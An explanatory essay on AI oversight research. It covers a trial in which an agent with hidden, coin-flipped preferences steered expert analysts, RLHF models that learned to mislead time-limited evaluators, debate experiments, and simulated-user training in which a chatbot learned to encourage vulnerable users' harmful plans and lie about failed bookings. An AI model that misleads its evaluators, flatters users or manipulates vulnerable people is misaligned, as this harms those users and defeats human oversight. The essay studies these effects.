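Each participant acted as lead analyst for a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised a voluntary advisory service. The cooperative's board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or stop it. The board was looking for a productivity gain of about 3–4%, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial. Participants spent about an hour with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs its own analysis code, then submitted an estimate and a recommendation.

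The work involved five decisions, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out with their options:

| Decision | Options | Why the choice matters |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | Buying more fertiliser could raise the first and lower the second |
| How to compare farms | Adjusted levels, or difference-in-differences | The first compares farms' results directly, the second how much they changed |
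| Which farms to cover | All members, or enrolled farms only | Farms that chose the service may benefit more than the rest would |
| How to weight farms | By production, or equally | Large farms count for more in the first |
| What to recommend | Extend the service, or stop it | This is the board's decision |

For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), it was not allowed to falsify data and had to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

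### Why a coin flip measures deference

Researchers usually study overreliance by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they accept it. This method works only for questions that have a right answer, and whether large farms should count for more than small ones is not such a question.

Counting how often analysts agree with an ordinary agent wouldn't measure its influence either, because both may have learned the same methods from the same textbooks. When Herdağdelen and colleagues ran the agent without an assigned lean, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If most analysts would have chosen those options anyway, they would often agree with the agent even if it had no influence on them.

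The coin flip solves this problem because it is unrelated to the data, the merits of the options or the analyst's training. Analysts whose agent favoured yield per hectare should be similar to those whose agent favoured yield per unit of cost, so a large difference between their choices must come from the agent.

An analyst who ignored the agent would still match its lean half the time. The participants matched it in 86% of the four analytical decisions. On average, then, 86% chose an option when the agent favoured it and 14% chose it when the agent favoured the alternative, a difference of 72 percentage points. The same figures give an estimate of how many decisions the agent settled. Call that share *f*, and suppose that the analysts made all other decisions without regard to the agent and so matched it half the time:

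*f + (1 − f) ÷ 2 = 0.86, so f = 0.72*

The agent settled about 72% of the decisions on this reading, and another 14% matched its lean by luck.

Comparing analysts who had an agent with analysts who didn't could have missed the agents' influence. About half the agents were assigned each preference, so their opposing effects would largely have cancelled out in the average.

### What the analysts did and what they remembered

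Participants often had no view for the agent to change. In 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before they had taken a position, and in 39% they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, the tendency of the first suggestion to pull the rest of a discussion toward it.

But 60% of people who had taken a side switched when the agent disagreed with them, 53 points more than when it agreed. That implies only about 7% switched when the agent agreed, so ordinary second thoughts don't explain most of the switching.

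According to IT之家, the effect did not vary reliably with research experience, education, self-rated expertise or trust in AI. The trial had only 50 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between novices and veterans. Nearly a third of them had at most two years' experience of analysis.

The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 points (p = 0.069). If the lean made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time, and researchers usually want that figure below 5%. Herdağdelen and colleagues also estimated whether the lean led people to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate. That effect was 23 points, but even less certain (p = 0.110).

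The agent could also influence the recommendation indirectly, because the first four choices shape the estimate, which determines whether the service clears the board's threshold. The researchers could predict 82% of the recommendations from the agent's leanings on those four choices alone, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. They labelled this analysis exploratory. There were only about three participants for each of the 16 possible combinations of leanings, so a rule that fits these people well may do worse on new ones. The mechanism is hard to doubt, though, because an analyst who changes what she measures will often get a different number.

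When the researchers asked participants to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Concealment seems too harsh a word for this, because participants recalled most of their decisions accurately, and people asked to justify a method usually give the reasons for it without naming the colleague who suggested it. But a manager reading these justifications would have had little idea how much the agent had contributed. The participants' confidence would not have helped either, since those who always followed the agent were as sure of their recommendations as everyone else.

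Herdağdelen and colleagues publicly registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Researchers register plans in advance so that they can't later choose the analysis that gives the most striking result. The delay matters little for the 72-point effect, because no reasonable choice of analysis could have produced it if there were no real effect. The delay could have mattered for the borderline effect on recommendations, but the researchers reported that it was not statistically significant.

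### When the advice is wrong

Medical experiments show how deference reduces accuracy when there is a right answer. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

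In the experiment reported in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, 20 radiology residents assessed written breast-imaging cases. Those with more training were also less prone to automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's recommendation despite contrary evidence. Their odds of showing it were 0.09 times those of residents with less training. Twenty people are too few to estimate that ratio precisely, but the direction agrees with the mammogram results.

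Experience may have made less difference in the Anthropic trial because there was no mistake to notice. A trained radiologist can see when a suggestion contradicts the case, but when an analyst chooses between two defensible methods, neither is wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more when advice is harder to check. Judgement calls are an extreme case because there is nothing to check them against.

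Evidence from programming fits this explanation. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals took the same data-science hiring test with the same AI agent. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output, but finished less of the test. Checking the cooperative's analysis in this way would have revealed nothing wrong with either option.

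In the developer survey *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), only 25% of respondents reported thoroughly reading every line of AI-generated code before running it, and 99.1% had at least once accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug.

A trial with real patients was more reassuring. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers tested whether an algorithm could tell which clinical notes came from doctors who had the chatbot's help. It did little better than guessing, scoring 0.57 where 1 would be perfect. The researchers regard this as compelling evidence that doctors weren't adopting the chatbot's content directly.

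The result is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the test is less sensitive to deference on particular decisions than one that randomly assigned the chatbot's preferences. If the chatbot favoured one treatment for one patient and a different one for the next, doctors could follow it every time without their notes looking unusual as a group.

### A mistake, or sensible use of a good adviser?

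The analysts had good reason to rely on the agent for much of the work. Serious flaws in method or code appeared in 55% of the analyses by a small group who worked without AI, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without it. This comparison was not one of the trial's four registered estimates, and the small size of the group without AI makes the 55% imprecise, but the gap is large.

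It also agrees with other evidence that agents are good at this kind of work. *AI is writing more research code Who is reviewing it?* (Singh, Reyes Retana Torre and Jones, 2026) cites a benchmark of econometric tasks in which agents' share of correct results rose from 79% to 97% once they could run and revise their own code.

Someone who has just watched an agent write better code than she could in the time available might reasonably trust its preferences about methods too. The participants knew causal inference but were new to the cooperative's field, and every option the agent might favor was defensible. They also could not know that its preferences were random, and it would be odd to ignore an adviser's preference when it usually carries some information.

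This defence is weak because skill with code is poor evidence of judgement about what should matter in an analysis. Agents scored between 77% and 81% on the test that Singh and colleagues use to hire research assistants, but the reasons for their analytical decisions were unclear. Whether large farms should count for more is also partly for the cooperative to decide, and its members might disagree with both the agent and the analyst. The analyst's job was at least to notice the choice and tell the board about it.

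The agent could argue persuasively for either option, since participants followed it whichever one it was randomly assigned to prefer. They could easily have asked it to make the case for the other option, but often did not, and it rarely explained why a competent expert might choose differently. It is understandable that each participant deferred on a defensible choice, but an organisation would be wrong to treat their signature as evidence of independent judgement.

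Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, found the result unsurprising because human analysts have always brought their own preferences to such work, and researchers already know how much a study's outcome can depend on choices they are free to make. A cooperative that hired a different analyst might have received a different recommendation with no AI involved.

Analysts' preferences vary, but copies of one model mostly share theirs. Suppose 100 teams study the same data and, without AI, would split evenly and independently on each of the four analytical decisions. About 6 teams would then make any particular set of four choices. If every team instead had an agent that favoured the same option on each decision, and teams chose that option 86% of the time, as in the trial, independently for each decision, about 55 teams would make the agent's four choices (0.86⁴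 ≈ 0.55). Readers of their reports would see what looked like broad agreement among independent experts. Lasser warns of a decision "monoculture", and Herdağdelen and colleagues are concerned that AI preferences will also settle decisions in AI safety research.

It is uncertain how much this happens in ordinary work. The trial's agent was told to take a side, and an agent without that instruction may push its preferences less. The trial also used only one task, with synthetic data. Lasser calls the task fairly low-stakes and value-neutral, and suspects that people are harder to influence on work they care more about.

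Experts' exposure to AI agents is easier to establish. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) found that 20% of 1,260 quantitative social scientists, and 39% of the economists among them, used coding agents more than once a week in early 2026. The survey recruited people for a study that offered access to Claude, so it may have attracted enthusiasts.

Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could present the best case for each option, or ask what the analyst thinks before giving their own view. Turner proposes standing instructions that make an agent point out such choices and explain why an analyst might disagree.

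Asking an agent to explain itself is probably not enough to keep experts from adopting its preferences. An earlier randomised trial with 52 developers, Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), found that AI assistance lowered their comprehension scores except when they used it for explanations instead of delegating the work. But in the cooperative trial, the agent gave analysts plenty of explanations, all favouring one side, and many analysts repeated them as their own. The coin-flip design could test whether hearing both sides makes a difference. If it does, the 72-point gap should shrink.

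### What the researchers hid, and why the risk was low

Participants knew they were working with an AI agent, but none knew or guessed that it had instructions to favour particular options, or that those options had been chosen by coin flip.

This is serious deception about the purpose of the work, but it could do little harm. Every option was defensible, the agent could not invent facts to support one, and the cooperative was fictional, so no farmer would lose a useful service because of the result. By contrast, Sabour and colleagues had assistants steer participants towards bad options, so they needed to tell participants the right answers afterwards.

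A debriefing after the cooperative task would have few false beliefs to correct. Researchers would mainly use it to explain the agent's hidden preference, and perhaps to give the arguments for the other options, in case an analyst went back to her own work with a new bias toward difference-in-differences.

If participants authorised the deception in advance, the trial would fit the American exemption for benign behavioural interventions fairly well. The difficult condition is that the intervention must not be embarrassing. Doing the statistical analysis is not embarrassing, but an expert may be embarrassed to learn that she defended, in her own words, a preference the agent had been assigned at random. A review board could reasonably regard that as a minor harm, which the debriefing can reduce by explaining how common the behaviour was.

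The result is also more informative because the agent was honest. If it had lied, the 72 points could have been due to the lies. KIberblick quotes the researchers' explanation that the agent's influence came from "making the case for only one option", which an agent can do without breaking a rule against deception.

### Why fifty experts were too few

The trial's main weakness is its small size, which ethics rules do not explain. Fifty people were plenty to detect an effect of 72 points, but too few to detect the direct effect on recommendations.

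Suppose that researchers want to repeat the trial to settle whether the 17-point effect is real. They put half the participants in each arm, one with an agent that favours extending the service and one with an agent that favours stopping it. They also want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it really is 17 points. If 58.5% recommend extending the service in one arm and 41.5% in the other, the standard approximation for the number of people needed in each arm is:

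*n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.585 × 0.415 + 0.415 × 0.585) ÷ 0.17² ≈ 130*

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The trial would need about 260 people, more than five times the number who took part. With 25 in each arm, a plain comparison of the two groups would detect a true 17-point effect less than a quarter of the time.

A more precise statistical analysis can reduce the number of participants needed. A plain comparison of two groups of 25 would have given a p-value of about 0.22, but the researchers reported 0.069, so their analysis was evidently more precise. If their p-value is two-sided, the same analysis would need around 120 people in total, still more than twice the original 50.

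Researchers would need far more participants to find out who defers to the agent. With equal numbers of novices and veterans, detecting that the agent moved novices' recommendations by 17 points more than veterans' would take roughly four times the sample needed to detect the basic effect. By a simple calculation, that is about 1,050 practitioners of causal inference.

At the £140 an hour that Hackenburg and colleagues paid their canvassers, hiring 260 experts for an hour and a half each would cost about £55,000 in fees, a considerable sum but one that a large AI company could afford. Finding the experts may be harder than paying them, since few people have the training and fewer still have the time. Researchers can hire thousands of members of the public through a survey website, but studying them wouldn't show how specialists behave.

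The researchers needed only to run the agent repeatedly to find that it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. They could do the same for the next Claude model on the day it came out, or for fifty versions of the instructions. But each new estimate of how much experts defer to the agent would require another group of experts.

Those experts would also have to be unaware of the agent's hidden preference. Anyone who has taken part and learned about it is of little use for a second trial, and many people who didn't take part now know about it too. Turner wrote within days of publication that every technology podcast he listened to seemed to have discussed the paper. Some of the analysts researchers recruit next will have heard those episodes, and researchers can't erase that memory before the trial as they could with a model.

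## Human evaluators misled by the models they judge

The cooperative's analysts chose among defensible options, so nobody could say that the agent had led them into a mistake. But much of what people check has a right answer, such as whether a program works. Overseers can be clearly wrong about such work, and the usual way of training language models may make these errors more likely.

### Two ways to win approval

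In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. The developer then trains the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Ratings are useful because rating an answer takes far less effort than finding out whether it is true, but raters can only reward what looks right to them.

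Suppose a model gives the right answer a share *c* of the time, and people approve a share *t* of its right answers and a share *f* of its wrong ones. Then:

*approval = c × t + (1 − c) × f*

With invented values of 50% for *c*, 60% for *t* and 40% for *f*, the approval rate is 50%. If training makes the model right 75% of the time, approval rises to 55%. Approval also rises to 55% if training teaches the model nothing about the subject but makes its wrong answers more convincing, so that people approve 50% of them. A developer who sees only the approval rate can't tell which has happened. A model-only experiment with an answer key can measure *c*, but measuring *f* requires human participants.

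### Three minutes to check an answer

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured both in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using small models and two tasks with known answers.

In the question-answering task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which would take most people a quarter of an hour to read. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

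The researchers tried two reward models for question-answering, one trained on people's ratings of similar arguments and one on the general preferences of chatbot users. They had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated human evaluation fairly well, since the evaluators also relied on a few simple tests.

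| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, chatbot users' preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first, the evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two possible answers, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

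The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF and ran slightly more tests, so they had not stopped trying. Before RLHF, a wrong program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but afterwards some wrong programs passed every test. In the question-answering task, wrong answers had more coherent arguments and more convincing invented evidence after RLHF. When the researchers trained the models on the answer key instead, correctness improved and approval of wrong outputs rose much less. This suggests that the RLHF models had learned to exploit the difference between what was rewarded and what was correct.

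The evaluators were probably harder to mislead than an ordinary crowd, because Wen and colleagues dropped ten of the 45 people they first hired for the question-answering task, particularly those who agreed blindly with the model's arguments.

### Whether ordinary training has this effect

Wen and colleagues presented their result as an unintended consequence of standard training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and disputed this. During training, the software had cut the passages so short that the model could not have worked out the answer in 86–88% of cases. The reward models did not receive the passages at all. Under these conditions, a model can still learn to sound convincing even though it can't learn to answer correctly.

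Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the chatbot users' preferences, but gave both models the full passages and switched to a newer language model that could handle them. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the passages again but kept their other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy did not fall. The shortening therefore accounts for much of the difference, but perhaps not all.

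*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team. They said that many companies shorten texts in training, and that they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate supervisors who have no time to check long articles. That situation is realistic, but their own evaluators did have the passage, so the reward model had less information than the people it stood in for. The original paper also did not mention that the passage was withheld. The critics' argument is stronger, at least for question-answering. The programming result is less affected, because the software shortened only about a third of the problems. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect there.

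The critique concerns how often ordinary training produces a misleading model. It does not undo what Wen and colleagues measured in people, who approved far more wrong answers from the trained model than from the untrained one. Nobody has shown the corrected model's answers to evaluators. Even if they approved 70% of its wrong answers, as in the original experiment, wrong answers that won approval would make up about 20% of its output:

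*0.28 × 0.70 ≈ 0.20*

The same calculation for the original experiment gives about 22% before training and 35% after. On this rough estimate, better training would leave fewer undetected errors than before, although each remaining error might be harder to catch.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised both the share of perfect satisfaction ratings and the frequency of misleading language. That frequency does not measure how many people were misled, and neither does the count of manipulative cues in the DeepMind studies.

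### Debates with human judges

If people can't tell a right answer from a convincing wrong one, a second model might help by attacking the first one's argument. This is the idea behind debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems defend opposing answers, and a less knowledgeable judge picks a winner. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute.

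Researchers usually compare debate with a single adviser who argues for one answer, and that answer is right half the time. The adviser represents a deliberately bad case of a model trained on approval, because it argues equally hard whether its answer is right or wrong.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had people play every role. Their 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debate team. Debaters could read a science-fiction story that was hidden from the judges. The judges had to answer a question about the story from the debaters' arguments and a few quotations that the software certified as genuine. Hiding the story from the judges imitated a gap in expertise, while the researchers still knew the right answer. Because the stories were fiction, judges could seldom guess the answer from general knowledge.

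*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) kept the hidden stories but used language models as debaters. Two later trials used real-world claims that judges had their own beliefs about. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) recruited equal numbers of people with mainstream and sceptical views about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used questions about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as debater and adviser.

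| Trial | People | Correct without help | Correct after one adviser | Correct after a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 19, as debaters and judges | Close to guessing | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 68 judges | 61% (adviser), 63% (debate) | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | 507 judges in five conditions | 51% (adviser), 41% (debate) | 49% | 58% |

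Debate did better than the single adviser by nine or ten points every time, but the level of accuracy varied much more. Judges did best in the trials with certified quotations, which a dishonest debater could not invent. Khan and colleagues warn that without certified quotations, a debater could make up an entire alternative story and the judge would have no way of knowing. Their 88% is therefore a poor guide to how judges would do when nobody can certify the evidence.

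The newest result is also weaker than the rise from 41% to 58% suggests. The judges happened to start below 50%, so answering at random the second time would have gained them almost nine points on average. The percentages imply that this condition had about 90 people, too few to show that 58% is better than chance. In a separate condition, however, people read a debate and then discussed it in groups. Their accuracy rose from 52% to 63% before the discussion began, so the two conditions together make a real benefit likely. The discussion added nothing, but combining the judges' separate votes, weighted by their confidence, produced 65% accuracy.

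A single adviser can often talk a judge out of the right answer. In 140 sessions of the COVID-19 trial, the judge began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one. The judge still had the right answer at the end of only 49% of those sessions.

More skilful arguments may make judges more accurate in a debate but less accurate when they hear from only one adviser. In the trial by Michael and colleagues, judges' accuracy in debates was 78% with GPT-4 and 84% with human debaters, who argued better. With one adviser, accuracy was 80% when the adviser was GPT-4 and 74% when it was a person. These differences between human and AI speakers could be due to chance, but Khan and colleagues found the same pattern more clearly with model judges. They had each speaker write several arguments and use the most persuasive one, which raised the judges' accuracy in debates and lowered it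 with one adviser.

In 2023, GPT-4 was so bad at deceiving judges that they were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer than when it argued for the right one. AI now persuades people better than champion debaters do in text conversations, at least when it can write at full speed, so a single AI adviser is probably more dangerous today than these early results suggest.

### When models do the judging

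Human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers often have a language model read the arguments and choose an answer. Khan and colleagues found that model judges were right 76% of the time after a debate, 54% after hearing a single adviser and 48% without help. People scored 12 to 24 percentage points higher, so testing only models would have badly underestimated how well people could judge.

In the COVID-19 trial, the error ran the other way. Models instructed to judge as people with the participants' backgrounds and beliefs reached up to 78.5% accuracy after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the people themselves. Rahman and colleagues see this as a sign that such models could supervise advanced AI. It is less encouraging for anyone who wants to predict human mistakes, because these models gave the same verdict as people only 66% of the time. Two judges with those levels of accuracy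 who made their mistakes independently would agree about 61% of the time:

*0.785 × 0.701 + 0.215 × 0.299 ≈ 0.61*

The invented personalities therefore told the researchers little about which claims would mislead a real person.

Carro and colleagues found that model judges mostly knew the right answers already. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% before the debates to 79% after, a drop that could be due to chance, while GPT-5.2's rose from 85% to 90%. The researchers also told models to hold a false general belief about each topic, to make them more like mistaken people. Debate then reduced Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13% to 8%. The researchers acknowledge that they may have given the models conflicting instructions, since the prompt asked them to answer from an assigned viewpoint but also to change their minds if the arguments were good enough.

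Model judges do not have to resemble people if a developer intends to use them as the actual overseers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), for example, treats debate mainly as a way to produce rewards for training, not as help for human judges. Model-only experiments can then test whether the judge is misled. But people will still have to decide whether to trust the automated judge, and they need evidence they can assess themselves to make that decision.

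### Cost, expertise and realism

Ethics rules hardly restrict these trials. Judges know that some answers are wrong, and they lose at most a small bonus for a mistake. An ethics committee at the University of Buenos Aires approved the trial by Carro and colleagues, and the participants gave informed consent. A review board also approved the study by Rahman and colleagues. A misleading claim about COVID-19 could leave someone with a false belief about their health, but giving participants the right answers in a debriefing should remove most of that risk.

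Evaluators' fees are a moderate expense. For 250 questions, Wen and colleagues showed people outputs from the models before and after training, which makes 500 verdicts. At the maximum rates they paid, those verdicts would cost $1,500 for one version of the question-answering task and $4,500 for programming. Hiring and training good judges also takes time. Khan and colleagues used more than a thousand hours of judges' time, and Rahman and colleagues screened 650 people to find their 68. Computing can be a limit as well. Each corrected training run by Chandna and colleagues took eight high-end processors about three days, and they said a tight budget kept them from running some experiments.

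When errors are rare, a realistic trial would need many more hours of review. Suppose a coding assistant is wrong 2% of the time and researchers want to see how people handle 250 of its errors. Evaluators would have to review 12,500 programs, which at ten minutes each would take about 2,080 hours, or more than a year of full-time work for one person. Researchers avoid this by including many more errors than people normally encounter. But an evaluator who knows that half the outputs may be wrong will probably look harder than an engineer whose assistant has been right all week. The existing trials may therefore underestimate how many errors get through in practice.

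*Confirmation bias* (2025) comes closer to ordinary use. It reports two studies in which people judged answers from an AI system they knew to be usually, but not always, right. In one study, participants could check GPT-4's claims online, and half also received GPT-4's guidance on how to check them. The paper concludes that giving such judges meaningful help is difficult.

Short time limits, by contrast, tend to make evaluators easier to mislead in a trial than at work, where a professional who doubts an answer can often take another hour, ask a colleague or refuse to approve it. None of the trials shows how many of Wen and colleagues' misleading programs would have passed a normal code review.

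Expertise is the hardest limit to remove, because neither paying more judges nor relaxing the ethics rules would solve it. Researchers can score a judge only if they know the right answer, but the worry about advanced AI concerns work that no available expert can check. Hiding a story from the judge creates a gap in knowledge that researchers can close at will, but it doesn't reproduce a gap in reasoning ability, where the judge has all the evidence and still can't follow the argument. Carro and colleagues came somewhat closer by using technical subjects, but they wrote the true and false statements themselves and no specialist verified them.

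### Overseers whose decisions have consequences

Ethics rules would seriously limit research that misleads people at work. For example, researchers might want to know how many convincing errors a hospital pharmacist misses on a busy afternoon when she approves prescriptions drafted by an AI system. They could add errors to some of the drafts in her queue without telling her which ones, but any error she missed could harm a patient who had never agreed to take part.

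A milder version seems acceptable. The pharmacist and the hospital could agree in advance to occasional test errors, much as employees agree to mock phishing emails, and the software could block every altered prescription after she had made her decision. Some risk would remain, because false cases would take time away from real ones. She could also lose her job over a poor score, so the researchers would have to keep individual results from her employer.

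This safeguard works only because the researchers know which prescriptions are wrong. But Wen and colleagues worried about errors that a model trained on approval would produce without anyone planning them. If researchers put such a model into a working pharmacy to see what its overseer missed, they could not block errors they had not noticed themselves. A second team could check every prescription thoroughly before it reached a patient, but that would be expensive and would fail wherever the model misled both teams. A review board should refuse a trial that relies on real patients to reveal the mistakes.

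Researchers could avoid part of the problem by using old cases. They could give pharmacists real prescriptions from several years ago, with a new model's recommendations, and compare their decisions with what the hospital later learned about each patient. The researchers would not need to invent errors, and no one's treatment would depend on the result. But pharmacists who know that no one's treatment is at stake might check more or less carefully than they do when a patient is waiting.

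## Replacing people with simulated users

Researchers who aren't allowed to test a manipulative chatbot on people struggling with addiction can have a language model play those people instead. Simulated users cannot relapse or lose savings, and researchers can create thousands of them in an afternoon. Supporters of this approach accept that influence depends on the person as well as the model, and they offer a stand-in for the person. That makes theirs the hardest reply to dismiss when someone claims that some safety questions need human participants. If the stand-in is good enough, researchers can use models alone to run experiments that a review board would forbid on people.

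### Training a chatbot on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment of this kind in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. At the time, AI companies were becoming interested in training chatbots on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which cost the companies nothing. But users may also reward flattery, or a lie they haven't yet discovered.

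The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked to simulated users and a second language model rated its replies as those users might. The researchers then trained the model towards the best-rated replies and away from the worst-rated ones, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving. There were four settings:

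- **Therapy:** users described a temptation, such as drug use or violence, and the model learned to encourage them.
- **Booking:** the booking software failed, which users could not see. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip.
- **Advice:** users wondered whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the model learned to leave out the risks.
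- **Politics:** users asked about divisive issues, and the model learned to agree with even their most extreme views.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

At first, every simulated user rewarded encouragement. Williams and colleagues thought this unrealistic for therapy, where many people would rather hear an uncomfortable truth, so they divided the therapy users into a majority who preferred sound advice and a minority who rewarded encouragement. The minority's background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when this minority made up only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while advising everyone else appropriately. It did the same when the descriptions did not mention gullibility. The model learned this without being told to target anyone, because treating the two groups differently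 earned the most approval.

The researchers then tried to prevent this by mixing in examples of safe behaviour, up to 75% of the training data, but the model remained almost as harmful in the therapy setting. It scored better on public tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), so it looked safer than it was. Those tests would have been little help in detecting the harm, because the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original model.

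Filtering the training data worked better. GPT-4o-mini removed conversations it judged harmful, which often reduced the problem. But in the booking setting, the model stopped lying about bookings and started asking users whether they really wanted to travel, which the filter often didn't flag as harmful.

### Why no board would allow it with real people

The model could learn which replies vulnerable people reward only by trying harmful ones on them, and training then made the successful ones more common. With real participants, researchers could not have minimised the harm without removing what the model was learning from.

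The therapy setting had 76,800 opening messages. If a different person had written each one and 2% of them had been vulnerable, the chatbot would have been learning to encourage the worst impulses of about 1,500 people. Researchers can use a debriefing to correct a false belief about an invented fund, but they can't undo an overdose that way. Informed consent wouldn't solve the problem either, because someone who depends too much on a chatbot can't easily judge whether to keep talking to it. Williams and colleagues also mention cost, because with real users each round would have required releasing a new model and collecting new ratings.

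Simulation let the researchers change one thing at a time, such as reducing the share of vulnerable users from 100% to 2%, giving the same user two different personalities, or repeating the training with a different safeguard. They showed that training on approval can produce a model that singles out vulnerable users, and that standard tests can miss this behavior. These findings warrant developers' attention even before a trial on people.

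But the simulation could not show that real people reward such treatment, because the researchers built that response into the simulated users. In the advice setting, users who took the harmful action always had a good experience and could then rate the chatbot more highly, which the researchers admit is unrealistic. The model greatly increased the share of users who took that action, but GPT-4o-mini simulated those users.

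Williams and colleagues reply that their result matters as long as a small fraction of real users give ratings like these, and it is hard to doubt that some do. They also cite the trial by Wen and colleagues as evidence from real people, but the evaluators in that trial were checking answers and programs, not asking for help with an addiction.

### Counting attempts instead of successes

Researchers can avoid relying on a simulated user's reactions by not measuring them. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach with the Attempt to Persuade Eval, the test in which models were willing to persuade others to commit crimes that the models would not assist with directly.

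The test has 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI, and plainly harmful acts such as torture. One model is told to argue for a statement. GPT-4o plays a person who rejects it, with a starting belief of at most 20 out of 100. The two models talk for three rounds, and other models label each of the persuader's messages as an attempt to persuade, a refusal, or neither.

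In their first replies, all the models argued for the harmless statements. Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted persuasion on the plainly harmful ones about 30% of the time. GPT-4o attempted it on 59 of 100 harmful topics, but refused every time when asked for direct help with the same acts. After the researchers retrained GPT-4o to remove its safeguards, it attempted persuasion on 93% to 100% of the statements in each of five harmful subcategories. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may be different now, but a developer can run the test on a new model in about ten minutes.

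The labels seem fairly reliable. They matched the majority view of three researchers in 84% of a sample that left out refusals, which are easy to recognise. Even a measurement of propensity depends partly on which model plays the user. GPT-4o refused 28% of the harmful requests when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but only 19% when Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

Kowal and colleagues deliberately left belief change out of their evaluation. Their software can ask the simulated person for an updated belief after each message, but they reported no results from it. They consider even a failed attempt worrying, because the same argument might work on someone else. The test also doesn't grade how persuasive an attempt is, so a clumsy argument for joining a terrorist group counts as much as a persuasive one. The researchers tried having a model rate persuasive strength on a 100-point scale, but its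 ratings were hardly better than guesses.

### Simulated participants beside real ones

Researchers can test whether simulation can also supply the missing measure of efficacy by running the same experiment on people and on models. The best evidence that it can comes from *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, in which Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments. Its predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, and its predictions were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. The published version, *Large language models can predict results social science experiments*, covers 119,330 participants. Many of the experiments were published after GPT-4's training data ended, so it could not have memorised their results.

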